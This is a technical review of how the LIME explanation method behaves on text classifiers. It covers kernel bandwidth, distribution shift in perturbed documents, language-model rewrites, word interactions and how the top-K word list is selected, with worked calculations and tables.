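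Suppose a word raises the output by 0.14 when it appears alone and lowers it by 0.06 in the full text, and its effect changes linearly between the two. The table shows the weight LIME would assign to the word at four bandwidths.

| Bandwidth ν | Sample weight with half the words missing | Average share of words missing in the formula | Standard error relative to default | Weight of the example word |
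|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 1.00 | 50% | 0.9 | +0.040 |
| 0.25 (default) | 0.50 | 37% | 1.0 | +0.013 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 20% | 1.6 | −0.019 |
| 0.05 | 0.00000004 | 11% | 2.9 | −0.037 |

At the default bandwidth, LIME would list the word as evidence for the class, although deleting it from the full text would raise the classifier's output. A narrower bandwidth corrects the sign but makes the weight noisier, since fewer samples influence it. At a bandwidth of 0.05, a user needs about eight times as many samples for the same precision, assuming equally large residuals. The narrowest bandwidth in the table still gives only about 60% of the word's true effect in the full text.

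None of this matters for a model that adds up word scores, because Δ(u) is then the same for every u.

### Why a very narrow bandwidth fails

If the bandwidth is small enough, LIME can fail to produce an explanation. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) showed this in *S-LIME* on tabular data, using a random forest trained on measurements of wines. At a bandwidth of 0.75, the default for tabular data, LIME gave one wine an ordinary list of feature weights. At 0.1, all the feature weights were zero, because nearly all of the sample weight was on the wine itself and the regression had almost nothing to compare it with. Raising the bandwidth from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features.

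One proposal is to draw samples whose typical distance from the original matches the bandwidth, and to weight them equally. As the bandwidth shrinks, the surrogate's coefficients then approach the model's gradient, which is the rate at which its output changes as each feature changes slightly. Of the features that a logistic regression used on the tabular dataset Compas, the share found by the explanation rose from 0.52 to 1.00 with this method. The method made almost no difference for decision trees, whose output is flat between jumps.

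Gaudel and colleagues conclude that their method has no version for text. The method requires a model that accepts features reduced by a few percent, but a word is either in a document or not. Even the perturbed document closest to the original is therefore missing a whole word.

Text LIME's explanations also collapse when the bandwidth is far below the default. The ridge penalty is negligible at the default bandwidth, but by the same calculation as before, with 5,000 samples of a 200-word text, it shrinks the differences between word weights by about a third at a bandwidth of 0.01 and by more than 99% at 0.001.

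With its default settings, image LIME gives a sample with just one region missing a weight of only about 10⁻⁷. Tan and colleagues also point out that image LIME keeps or removes each region with equal probability, so with 20 regions only about 2 samples in 100,000 have at most one missing. Text LIME samples close to the original far more often and gives those samples much more weight. With 20 distinct words, one sample in 20 lacks exactly one word, and its weight is above 0.99.

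Tan and colleagues' alternative, GLIME, builds the sample weights into the sampling by drawing nearby samples more often and counting every sample equally. They prove that this version of GLIME converges to the same explanation as the version of LIME it replaces, and that it needs far fewer samples when the sample weights are tiny. LIME's default sample weights for text are not tiny, so the gain would be modest. By the standard-error formula, sampling in proportion to these weights would reduce the error of a word's weight in the explanation by about 14%.

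The GLIME paper's one experiment on text used DistilBERT and 100 IMDb film reviews. GLIME's explanations were more stable than LIME's across the bandwidths tested, and at a bandwidth of 0.25 LIME's R² was close to zero. The R² result probably doesn't apply to LIME's default settings for text. The appendix doesn't state which distance the experiment used. With the distance used for images, a bandwidth of 0.25 gives a far narrower neighbourhood than the text default. In LIME's text package, it would be a hundredth of the default bandwidth of 25.

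Stability is also a poor guide to quality at such settings. By the published formula, GLIME at a bandwidth of 0.25 removes each feature with a probability of about 10⁻⁷. For an input with 20 features, a run of 1,024 samples would almost always be 1,024 copies of the original. A surrogate fitted to identical copies gives the same result every time and contains no information about the features. On images, GLIME's lists of the top 20 regions had an average overlap (from 0 to 1) of 0.998 at this bandwidth and 0.772 at twice the bandwidth. If the software follows the formula, the 0.998 may be due more to a lack of deletions than to a good explanation.

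### When distant samples hide local effects

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) argue in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that loose sampling can also let features that matter across the whole dataset hide features that matter only near the explained case. Their main illustration is an artificial dataset with two features, in which the two classes form interlocking crescents. They used LIME to explain a random forest's predictions for three points in different parts of the plane. The forest's boundary between the classes ran in a different direction near each point, but LIME's straight-line approximations all had similar slopes, close to the overall trend.

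To measure the problem, they checked how well each surrogate separated the classifier's two predicted classes at random points in a small sphere around the explained case. This report calls that behavioural accuracy for small changes. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. LIME averaged between 0.64 and 0.89 on five datasets. Tuning the bandwidth clearly helped only on the artificial data. On the four real datasets, it changed the score by at most 0.03 in either direction. Their own method looks for the nearest point where the classifier's prediction changes and samples around that point instead. It averaged between 0.79 and 0.98.

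All five datasets were numerical, including "news", which consists of numerical attributes of online articles rather than their words. The tabular LIME that Laugel and colleagues tested also draws its samples from the range of the entire dataset, whereas text LIME uses only words from the text being explained. But text LIME's samples include fragments that are far from the full text, and this causes an analogous error for the example word in the table above, whose effect in heavily cut documents hides its effect in the full text.

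### Do the perturbed documents look like real documents?

Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, tested whether LIME's samples can be distinguished from the kind of text the model learned from. They repeated the newsgroup experiment from the original LIME paper, using a support vector machine that represented each post as counts of words from a 19,666-word vocabulary. They trained it on 1,079 posts and explained its predictions on 717 others.

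For each of the 717 posts, a statistical test compared n perturbed documents with the n most similar training posts. The test used the maximum mean discrepancy, which is calculated by finding the function whose average differs most between the two samples. A large enough difference is evidence that the samples come from different distributions, and the threshold was set to give a 5% false alarm rate. The test was run once on the documents, to detect data shift, and once on the classifier's outputs for them, to detect label shift.

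| Documents per sample (n) | Posts with data shift, of 717 | Posts with label shift, of 717 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 417 | 239 |
| 5 | 681 | 209 |
| 10 | 710 | 336 |
| 20 | 717 | 515 |
| 50 | 717 | 697 |
| 100 | 717 | 716 |
| 200 | 717 | 717 |
| 500 | 717 | 717 |

With 20 or more documents, the test found a data shift for every post. A similar experiment on images gave the same result. Rahnama and Boström conclude that random perturbation is an unreliable way to generate data for LIME and suggest using training examples near the explained one instead.

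The test shows that LIME's perturbed documents differ from the training posts, but some difference is unavoidable. Each perturbed document contains only words from one post, while the training posts contain thousands of others. Even an ideally local method, which deleted a single word from each copy of the post, would fail the test with a large enough sample, because its samples would all be nearly identical to that post. The test therefore can't distinguish harmful distortion from the difference that comes from staying close to one text.

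Larger samples make a given difference easier to detect, so the growing number of detections doesn't mean that the shift grows with n, either. Rahnama and Boström also report that the average discrepancy for the documents rises from 0.42 at n = 2 to 87.35 at n = 500, which they interpret as increasing divergence. Divided by n, however, the discrepancy is 0.21 at n = 2, 0.28 at n = 20 and 0.17 at n = 500. The reported discrepancy looks like a test statistic that grows with the sample size while the underlying difference stays about the same or shrinks.

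Their other charge is that LIME's surrogates had fidelity scores "not much better than random". They define fidelity as

F = 1 / (|f − g| + 1),

where f is the model's output and g is the surrogate's. If both lie between 0 and 1, the score can't fall below 0.5, even when the model is certain of one class and the surrogate of the other. An error of 0.1 scores 0.91 and an error of 0.5 scores 0.67. Two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 score 0.77 on average. A surrogate that scored 0.6 would thus be worse than random guessing, although 0.6 looks slightly better than the minimum. Without a stated baseline, the comparison with "random" is hard to interpret. (A linear surrogate can produce values outside the range from 0 to 1, so scores below 0.5 are possible but require errors larger than 1.)

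The link between shift and poor fit is also weaker than the general conclusion implies. The negative correlation appeared only in some cases, and it doesn't show that making the documents more natural would improve the surrogate. Using nearby training posts instead would create a new problem, because two posts on the same subject differ in many words, and any of those words could account for a difference in the classifier's output.

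### Is the output on a broken text the model's true behaviour?

In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue against deleting words to create the documents LIME learns from. They say a classifier learns from natural sentences, so its output on a fragment such as "movie bad" is unreliable and adds noise to LIME's surrogate model.

A reasonable reply is that a classifier accepts any string, so its output on "movie bad" is as much a part of its behavior as its output on a full sentence, and odd outputs on fragments are a fact about the classifier. "Noise" is also a misleading word when the classifier is deterministic, since the same fragment always gets the same output. Odd outputs on fragments shift the weights that LIME converges to as the number of samples grows, so drawing more samples will not average them away.

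The effect of deleting words depends on the model. A bag-of-words classifier ignores word order, so broken grammar doesn't affect it, but deletion can still push its inputs outside their normal range. In a text with 200 equally weighted words, each TF-IDF entry is about 0.07. If LIME deletes all but one of them, the remaining entry rises to 1, about 14 times its original value, and the training data may not have included any vector like this. A transformer uses word order, so the broken syntax can also affect its predictions.

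I think stating the explanation's purpose resolves most of the disagreement. Outputs on fragments can show how the classifier responds to the presence of words, but using them to predict its behaviour on ordinary reviews requires assuming that words act the same way in fragments as in full sentences. That assumption would fail completely for a classifier that applied one rule to full sentences and another to fragments, and at the default bandwidth LIME would mostly describe the rule for fragments. Rahnama and Boström's label-shift test shows that outputs on perturbed documents differ from outputs on similar real posts, but this isn't enough to establish whether the words have different effects in the two groups.

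### Replacing words instead of deleting them

LIME-LLM avoids fragments by having a large language model write the perturbed documents. For each list of zeros and ones, the language model keeps the words marked 1 and replaces those marked 0. The replacements are meant to preserve the classifier's original label in half of the texts and change it in the other half. The classifier then labels the texts, and LIME-LLM fits a linear surrogate as before. The sample weights combine word overlap with similarity in meaning. Mihaila and colleagues use only 20 texts for each explanation.

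They tested the method on BERT classifiers with 150 short texts, 50 from each of three datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, HateXplain contains hateful and offensive posts, and CoLA contains grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, of which they used only the ungrammatical ones. Human annotators marked the words that justified each label, and the score is the probability that an explanation ranks a marked word above an unmarked one (the ROC-AUC). Random rankings score 0.5.

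| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe (free paraphrases by a language model) | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Partition SHAP (removes groups of words) | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients (uses the model's internals) | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scores highest on all three datasets and beats LIME by a very large margin on CoLA. But these scores measure plausibility, which is agreement with human reasoning, not whether an explanation matches the classifier. In the newsgroup example, the classifier relied on "Posting" and "Host". A correct explanation would list those words and score badly, because no annotator would mark them as reasons to label a post atheist.

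The design may also favour agreement with people through its choice of words to mask. LIME-LLM preferentially masks words that seem important in advance, such as strong sentiment words, so that the language model can change the label. A prior judgement about which words should matter therefore partly shapes the data used to fit the surrogate. The result also depends on the language model. With the same classifier, the score on SST-2 falls from 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.578 with GPT-4.1.

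Mihaila and colleagues say that broken sentences provide no signal on CoLA, but an explanation without signal should score about 0.5. LIME's score of 0.255 on CoLA means that it consistently ranked the marked words below the others. If the ranking used signed weights, one possible cause is that LIME explained the same fixed class for every text. This would reverse the signs for CoLA and HateXplain, where the test texts all came from one side of the classification. The effect would roughly cancel out on SST-2, where the two classes were balanced, and the table shows this pattern. Reversing the rankings would give LIME 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both higher than LIME-LLM. This is a conjecture, and checking it would require the code.

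The baseline may also have used the wrong kernel width. The paper gives LIME's default as 0.75, but that is the default for tabular data, and the default for text is 25. If the experiment used 0.75 in the text package, a 20-word sentence with one word missing would have had a sample weight of about 0.003 instead of more than 0.99.

Replacement also changes what a word weight means. The weight of "great" now measures the effect of having "great" rather than whatever the language model wrote instead, whereas with deletion it measures the effect of having "great" rather than no word. Suppose a classifier adds 0.3 for "great", 0.1 for "decent" and −0.3 for "dreadful". Replacing "great" with "decent" implies a weight of 0.2, and replacing it with "dreadful" implies 0.6. Neither is wrong, but a user needs to know which comparison the number describes. The placeholder token in the attention model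 raised the same issue.

The largest gap is long texts, because Mihaila and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't explored how the method scales with length. A text with 200 distinct words would need 201 coefficients, about ten times the number of rewritten texts. The regression could then produce an answer only with a strong penalty or by keeping just a few of the words beforehand. More rewrites would fix this, but each one requires the language model to write another long document.

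### When the classifier is a large language model

The dispute now extends to large language models, which people increasingly prompt to classify text. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that tests based on changing the input are unreliable for such models. Their position paper is about the explanations that language models give of their own answers, and it doesn't test LIME. Its objections still apply to LIME, which relies on the same kind of changed input.

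Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, which adds noise that LIME can average out. If the model returns only a label, and two labels are equally likely, the residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.5. At the default settings, the standard error of a word weight is then about 0.02, five times the value in the earlier example. Words with large positive or negative weights would still stand out, and users who can read the model's probabilities for each label avoid much of this noise.

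Tiny changes, such as a missing comma, can also alter the classifier's answer. LIME's deletions could then change the output for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the deleted words. These erratic changes mostly end up in the residuals, which lowers R², so a user has some chance of noticing them.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also note that a language model may keep predicting a sentiment after all the sentiment words have been removed, because it relies on what it learned in training. I don't see this as a failure of perturbation, because if the output stays the same whatever LIME deletes, the word weights will be close to zero, which correctly indicates that the prediction didn't depend on those words. The paper allows a similar reading, in which an unchanged prediction is evidence against an explanation that credits the deleted words.

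Refusals are harder to deal with. Given a garbled text, a language model may return a refusal or a request for the missing part instead of a label. LIME needs a number for every perturbed document, so the user has to decide whether to count a refusal as zero, count it as one half or discard the sample. Because every run includes heavily cut documents, that decision could affect the weights as much as the words do.

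## What does a linear surrogate miss when words act together?

Even with unlimited samples and perfectly natural perturbed documents, LIME would describe a model by adding up one number per word. Some models are additive in this way, meaning that each word changes the output by a fixed amount, whatever else the text contains. But if a word's effect depends on which other words are present, the words interact, and no set of word weights can reproduce the model's output on every perturbed document.

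Words can interact in several ways. A negation reverses the effect of another word, as in "not good". Two words can be redundant, like the earlier pair "excellent" and "superb", where either may be enough. A phrase can also matter only as a whole, like "out of order" in a complaint about a lift, where none of the three words indicates a fault by itself.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns a sentiment classifier's score from positive to negative. Methods that give each word one number assign positive numbers to both "never" and "fails", which doesn't show that the two words work as a pair. The positive number for "fails" may be correct for this sentence, since deleting the word could well lower the score. But a reader would probably take it to mean that the classifier treats "fails" as praise.

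Suppose "good" raises a classifier's score by 0.4 on its own, "not" has no effect on its own, and the two together lower the score by 0.4. Their joint contribution is 0.4g − 0.8gn, where g and n are 1 if "good" and "not" are present and 0 otherwise. In a long review that contains both, deleting "good" raises the score by 0.4 and deleting "not" raises it by 0.8. With a wide bandwidth, LIME gives "not" a weight of −0.4 and "good" a weight of zero, because "good" raises the score in samples without "not" and lowers it in samples with "not", and the two effects cancel. At the default bandwidth, the weights are about −0.51 for "not" and −0.11 for "good".

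### How much of the output can word weights explain?

The size of the loss has an exact expression if deletions are simple enough. Let sⱼ be +1 if word j is present and −1 if it is absent. Any function of word presence then has exactly one expansion of the form

f = a₀ + Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ aⱼₖsⱼsₖ + (terms for three or more words).

The expansion has 2ᵈ coefficients. Kang and colleagues call it the Fourier transform of the model's output.

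Now suppose that a fair coin decides, separately for each word, whether the word stays. Every product of s's then has a mean of zero and a variance of one, and different products are uncorrelated. The variance of the output is therefore the sum of all the squared coefficients except a₀². If a linear surrogate has the intercept b₀ and the coefficients bⱼ, its mean squared error is

(a₀ − b₀)² + Σⱼ (aⱼ − bⱼ)² + Σⱼ<ₖ aⱼₖ² + (squares of the higher coefficients).

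The best it can do is to set each b equal to the matching a. The pair and higher terms stay in the error whatever the surrogate's coefficients are, so

R² = Σⱼ aⱼ² / (sum of all squared coefficients except a₀²).

The best linear fit explains only the share of the variance that comes from single words. For the "not good" pair, the contribution 0.4g − 0.8gn equals −0.2sₙ − 0.2s₉sₙ, where s₉ stands for "good" and sₙ for "not", so this share is one half. For a rule that returns 1 only if p particular words are all present, the share is p/(2ᵖ − 1), which is 67% for two words, 43% for three and 16% for five.

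In LIME's sampling, documents that keep one word tend to keep others, so the terms of the expansion become correlated. Some of the variation due to an interaction then varies with the share of the text that remains, which a linear surrogate can capture. In a long text with a wide bandwidth, LIME's R² for the two-word rule works out to 75% instead of 67%.

### Two words and three rules

Mardaoui and Garreau derived LIME's limiting weights for a rule that needs p particular words. The weight of a word in the rule exceeds that of an unrelated word by

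(αₚ − αₚ₊₁) / (α₁ − α₂),

where αₚ is the average, over all random deletions, of a document's sample weight if it keeps p given words and of zero if it doesn't. With a wide bandwidth and a long text, αₚ is about 1/(p + 1), and the weights of unrelated words are close to zero. A word in the rule therefore gets about 1 if p = 1, 0.5 if p = 2 and 0.3 if p = 3.

LIME's limit coefficients are linear in the model, so the same result covers other rules. Let z₁ and z₂ each be 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if it is absent. The rule "both words needed" is z₁z₂, and each word gets a coefficient of 0.5. "Either word suffices" is z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂, so each word gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. "Exactly one of the two" is z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂, so each word gets 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.

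At the default bandwidth, documents with fewer deletions count for more, which raises the weight for z₁z₂ from 0.50 to about 0.63. The table's default-bandwidth weights and R² values are new calculations for a long text, based on LIME's sampling rule, and do not appear in Mardaoui and Garreau's paper.

| Rule | Output on the full text | Output after deleting one of the words | Weight of each word, wide bandwidth | Weight of each word, default | R², default |
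|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words needed | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Either word suffices | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Exactly one of the two | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | −0.26 | 0.17 |

With a wide bandwidth, the first two rules get identical word weights, although deleting one word changes the output completely under the first rule and not at all under the second. Only the intercepts differ, at −0.17 and +0.17. The default bandwidth gives the two rules different weights, but a user who sees two words at 0.37 can't tell whether they are redundant evidence or each add 0.37. The third rule is the worst case, because both words control the output but their weights don't show it when the bandwidth is wide.

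Like LIME, the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, gives each word a weight of 0.5 under either of the first two rules. For redundant words, this is a sensible way to divide credit, and better than the zero each would get from a single-deletion test, but it is wrong as a prediction of what happens when somebody deletes one of them.

Mardaoui and Garreau tested LIME on a decision tree that returns 1 if a Yelp review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". They ran LIME 100 times on a review with 35 distinct words, including all three, and the weights agreed with their formula. The three words stood out from the rest, and "food" stood out most. In a long text at the default bandwidth, the formula gives about 0.57 for "food" and 0.20 for each of the other two. These weights summarize well which words the tree uses, but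 they don't show that deleting any one of the three from the review leaves the output at 1. Without "food", the review still contains "about" and "everything", and without either of those, it still contains "food".

### Why even logistic regression has interactions

Logistic regression on word presence, one of the simplest text classifiers, is additive in the log-odds, L = b + Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ. But LIME normally explains the probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴸ), which flattens near 0 and 1. This flattening creates interactions between words that are absent from the log-odds.

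Suppose b is zero and a long review contains two words that each add 2.3 to the log-odds, while the other words add nothing. The log-odds are 4.6 with both words present, 2.3 with one, and 0 with neither, so the probabilities are 0.990, 0.909, and 0.500. Deleting one word therefore lowers the probability by 0.08, and deleting the other as well lowers it by a further 0.41, about five times as much, though both words have the same coefficient. In terms of probability, they look like redundant evidence. By the same averaging as before, LIME gives each word a weight of about 0.20 at the default bandwidth, two and a half times the effect of deleting it from the full review.

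The gap is wider if the same evidence is spread across many words. If 200 words each add 0.023 to the log-odds, the full text again gets a probability of 0.990, and deleting one word lowers it by about 0.0002. LIME's limiting weight is about 0.0013 per word, roughly six times as large, because most of its perturbed documents lie on a steeper part of the curve. This inflates all the weights about equally, so it hardly changes the ranking of the words. But someone who used the weights to judge how easily an edit could overturn a confident prediction would badly overestimate the effect of small edits.

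One remedy is to give LIME a prediction function that returns log-odds. If the classifier is a logistic regression on word presence, the surrogate then recovers every coefficient exactly, given enough samples. TF-IDF features would still add interactions through their rescaling. However, log-odds exaggerate differences in probability that are too small for anyone to notice. The step from 0.999 to 0.9999 is 2.3 in log-odds, as large as the step from 0.50 to 0.91, and it counts just as much in the regression. Probabilities are therefore a better choice than log-odds for a user who wants to know how far the reported probability would move, rather than how the model combines evidence.

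### Measurements on language models

The examples so far don't show how common interactions are. Kang and colleagues measured this for neural networks by comparing linear explanations with explanations that include interactions. Listing all candidate interactions isn't practical for long texts, since 300 words form about 45,000 pairs and 4.5 million triples. Their method, SPEX, assumes that only a few coefficients in the expansion above are large.

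SPEX masks words in a fixed pattern that sorts the coefficients into groups, and it measures only the sum of each group. If one large coefficient dominates a group, shifting the masks changes the sign of that coefficient's contribution in a sequence that identifies the words involved. Error-correcting codes use the same mathematics to repair damaged messages. SPEX then subtracts the interaction it has found and repeats the search on what remains.

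They tested the methods on three tasks. In the first, a DistilBERT model classified the sentiment of film reviews, with 20 reviews in each length range. The other two were DROP (questions that require counting or arithmetic on a passage) and HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles). For these, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters generated the answers, and the methods explained how readily it produced its original answer. A placeholder token replaced masked words or sentences. The scores are R² on 10,000 random masks per text, with each word or sentence masked half of the time.

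| Task | Length | LIME (linear) | Single words or sentences plus all pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 0.62 | too many pairs | 0.76 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | too many pairs | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.46 | too many pairs | 0.55 |
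| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | too many pairs | 0.63 |

LIME's low scores on the reviews come from interactions between words, not from too few samples. The longer texts had roughly 27,000 to 43,000 masks each, enough that estimation error should lower a linear fit's score by less than two percentage points. A second linear method, fitted directly to coin-toss masks, scored within 0.01 of LIME at every review length. The classifier always gives the same output for the same masked text, so whatever the best linear fit misses must be interaction. For reviews of 256 to 511 words, that is about 38% of the variance. SPEX, a method designed to find interactions, recovers 14 percentage points of it, leaving more than half unexplained.

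LIME's score falls from 0.83 to 0.59 as reviews get longer, but most of the fall comes before they reach 64 words. Between the 64–127 and 1,024–2,047 word ranges, the score falls only from 0.66 to 0.59, and truncation may affect the longest reviews because DistilBERT normally reads no more than 512 tokens. On DROP and HotpotQA, the linear fit is better for the longest texts than for the shortest. The task seems to matter more than the number of words, since questions that require combining facts produce far more interaction between words than film reviews do.

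Two features of the test limit what it implies for LIME in ordinary use. When each word in a 300-word review has an even chance of being masked, nearly every masked copy keeps between 120 and 180 words. The scores therefore describe texts missing about half their words, while LIME at its default settings gives most weight to texts missing fewer. Kang and colleagues also explained the classifier's logit for the positive class, which is the raw score before conversion to a probability. The flattening of the probability near 0 and 1 therefore did not cause the interactions they found in the reviews, but it would add to them if LIME explained the probability.

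SPEX also needs many queries to the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces that number about tenfold. It queries the model on random masks, fits gradient-boosted decision trees (a sum of many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) to the outputs, and reads the interactions off the trees. The tests used film reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA texts of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images. The main text and the appendix name different Llama models for the two question-answering tasks, so it isn't clear which one produced those results.

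The linear baseline, a Lasso regression, stopped improving with more queries, as the variance formula predicts. ProxySPEX kept improving and fitted the outputs roughly 15% to 25% better on average. For a 300-word text, the smallest number of queries tested is about 4,900, close to LIME's default of 5,000. ProxySPEX already beat the linear fit with that few, while SPEX needed many more to match it. Accounting for interactions also changed which words looked important. Deleting the features that ProxySPEX picked moved the model's output over 20% further than deleting those the linear fit picked.

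An explanation with interactions is harder to read, though. About 200 coefficients were enough for ProxySPEX to keep its accuracy, but nobody can take in 200 words, pairs and triples at a glance, a difficulty Butler and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence is also narrow. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) rates SPEX as highly transferable in principle but notes that its tests cover only a handful of datasets.

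### Evidence from tabular data

Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) show in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* how an interaction can reverse the sign of a feature's contribution. They trained a random forest on passenger data from the Titanic and explained its prediction that a two-year-old boy in second class had a 0.964 probability of surviving. LIME gave his age a weight of −0.16, and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, gave it +0.41. The signs for his sex and ticket class also differed between the two methods.

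That disagreement doesn't prove an interaction, since the methods also differ in how they sample and what they compare the boy with. A third method, Break Down, gives cleaner evidence. It fixes one feature at a time at the boy's value and records how the average prediction changes. Second class contributed −0.07 when it came before age and +0.48 when it came after. In an additive model, the order would make no difference. Being in second class slightly lowered the forest's average prediction for male passengers but raised it a lot for a small child.

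In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu replaced LIME's linear surrogate with a non-linear one that can include interactions between features. Their method, HF-LIME, had an average error 64.8% lower than LIME's on five tabular datasets. Much of the gain comes from HF-LIME also drawing its samples closer to the explained case. LEMON, an earlier method that samples the same way but uses a linear surrogate, had an error 47% lower than LIME's. HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's, and this is the better estimate of what a non-linear surrogate adds. But for a neural network on the breast cancer data, at LIME's default bandwidth, HF-LIME had a higher error than LEMON (0.287 versus 0.228).

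Even the 32% can't be carried over to text. A tabular feature such as age can have a curved effect on its own, and a flexible surrogate gains from following that curve. In text LIME, a word is either present or absent, so a straight line fits its individual effect exactly and all the misfit comes from words acting together.

### Are most text predictions close to additive?

A defender of LIME can argue that these interactions are usually minor because many classifiers mostly add up evidence, and that a list of words is far easier to use than a list of pairs and triples. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) offers some support for the claim that interactions are minor. It reports that, for lists of ten items given to the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, single-item effects accounted for 87.3% of the variance in the output, and adding pairs raised the total to 96.8%. The linear fit for very short film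 reviews was almost as good, at 0.83.

Butler and colleagues also found that strong interactions usually come with strong effects for smaller subsets of the same words. If a pair matters, its two words tend to matter separately as well, so a linear surrogate is likely to give them some weight. A rule like "exactly one of the two words is present", which can hide both words from the surrogate, should then be rare. On film reviews and captioned images, their measure of this pattern stayed above 80%. However, all single-word terms pass automatically as long as the constant term is among the largest coefficients, so a high score is weaker evidence about pairs and triples than it seems.

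The reply is weakest for longer texts and harder tasks, where linear fits left about 40% of the variance unexplained for long reviews and about half or more on DROP and HotpotQA. Even when single words explain most of the variance, the explanation can still be wrong about a given phrase. Suppose the earlier "not good" example also contains 30 other words that each move the score by 0.2, some up and some down. If a coin toss decides whether each word is deleted, the best linear surrogate explains 89% of the variance. But it gives "good" a weight of exactly zero, although deleting that word from the full review changes the score by 0.4, twice as much as deleting any of the other 30.

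## When does a list of only a few words mislead?

An explanation can mislead even if every word weight is correct, because the user sees only K of the d weights. Suppose a classifier decides whether a complaint is urgent by adding up word scores in log-odds, and a complaint has 200 distinct words. Six of them add 0.4 each, 150 subtract 0.02 each, and the other 44 have no effect. The six add 2.4 and the 150 subtract 3.0, so the log-odds are −0.6 and the probability of "urgent" is 0.35. The classifier predicts "not urgent", but a list of the six largest weights contains only evidence for "urgent".

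Each entry in that list is correct. Deleting the six words lowers the probability to 0.05, and keeping only those six raises it to 0.92. But the list does not explain why the classifier did not treat the complaint as urgent.

One way to measure the omission is the share of the total absolute weight that the list covers:

share covered = Σ |βⱼ| over the K listed words / Σ |βⱼ| over all d words.

Here the share is 2.4/5.4, or 44%. The remaining evidence is spread across so many words that a longer list helps very little. Ten words cover 46%, and covering 90% takes 129. The sum of the listed weights doesn't become negative until the list reaches 127 words.

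A user can calculate the share of the total weight that a short list covers by asking LIME for all the weights, but sampling error biases the result downwards. Suppose a classifier uses only five of 200 words, each adding 0.1 to the probability, and the standard error of a weight is 0.004, as in the earlier calculation. The 195 irrelevant words then get random weights that average about 0.003 in absolute value and add up to about 0.6. The five words therefore appear to cover 45% of the total weight, when the true share is 100%.

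### How LIME chooses the words

The copy of LIME's source code on uithub contains three methods for choosing K words.

- Forward selection starts with an empty list. It tries each word in turn, fits a regression, and keeps the word that gives the highest R². It then tries each remaining word alongside the first, and continues until it has K words.
- The largest-weights method fits one regression to all d words, with a very small ridge penalty of 0.01, and keeps the K words with the largest absolute weights.
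- The Lasso path method fits a series of Lasso regressions with different penalties. Starting from the weakest penalty, the code moves towards stronger ones until at most K words have non-zero coefficients.

With the default setting, "auto", LIME uses forward selection if K is 6 or less and the largest weights if K is 7 or more. The documentation in *lime package* and R-universe's *Package 'lime'*, which covers the R version, give the same rule. The rule limits computation, because choosing six of 200 words takes 1,185 regressions by forward selection and one by the largest-weights method. LIME now uses the Lasso, which Ribeiro and colleagues used in the 2016 paper, only if the user selects it.

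The six-word lists common in LIME tutorials therefore come from a different method than the default ten-word list. Lightrun's *changing the num features parameter in explain instance gives very different results* reproduces a bug report from a user who expected a ten-feature list to contain the five-feature list plus five less important features, but it did not. Another user replied that explanations generally did grow this way below seven features, the point at which the code changes method. This evidence is anecdotal, and the first user built the model with LightGBM, so the data were probably tabular, but the code follows the same rule for text.

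### Refitting changes the weights

Refitting the surrogate on the K chosen words also changes their weights, as it did in the 101-word review. The size of the change follows from LIME's sampling rule. For a long text at the default bandwidth, with many samples,

refitted weight of word j ≈ βⱼ + (sum of the omitted words' weights) / (K + 4).

With a very wide bandwidth, the 4 in the formula becomes a 2. The formula is a new calculation, like those for the full regression, and it holds for any classifier if βⱼ is the word's limiting weight in the full regression. Refitting adds part of the omitted words' combined effect to each listed word's weight, so it changes nothing if the omitted weights add up to zero. In the urgent-complaint example, they add up to about −3.0.

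The table shows the formula's results for that complaint, on the assumption that LIME explains the log-odds. A regression on all 200 words would then be exact.

| Words in the list | Weights of strong words (true value +0.40) | Weights of weak words (true value −0.02) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | +0.40 | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| The six strong words | +0.10 | none listed | 0.14 |
| LIME's choice for K = 6 | three at +0.23 | three at −0.19 | 0.24 |
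| LIME's choice for K = 10 | six at +0.19 | four at −0.23 | 0.40 |

With many samples, forward selection picks a strong word first and a weak word second, then keeps alternating between the two kinds, so it does not end up with the six strong words. The rest of the text counts against "urgent" overall, so the log-odds tend to be lower when more of the text is present. A weak word's presence indicates how much of the text is present, so adding a weak word second improves the fit more than adding another strong word would.

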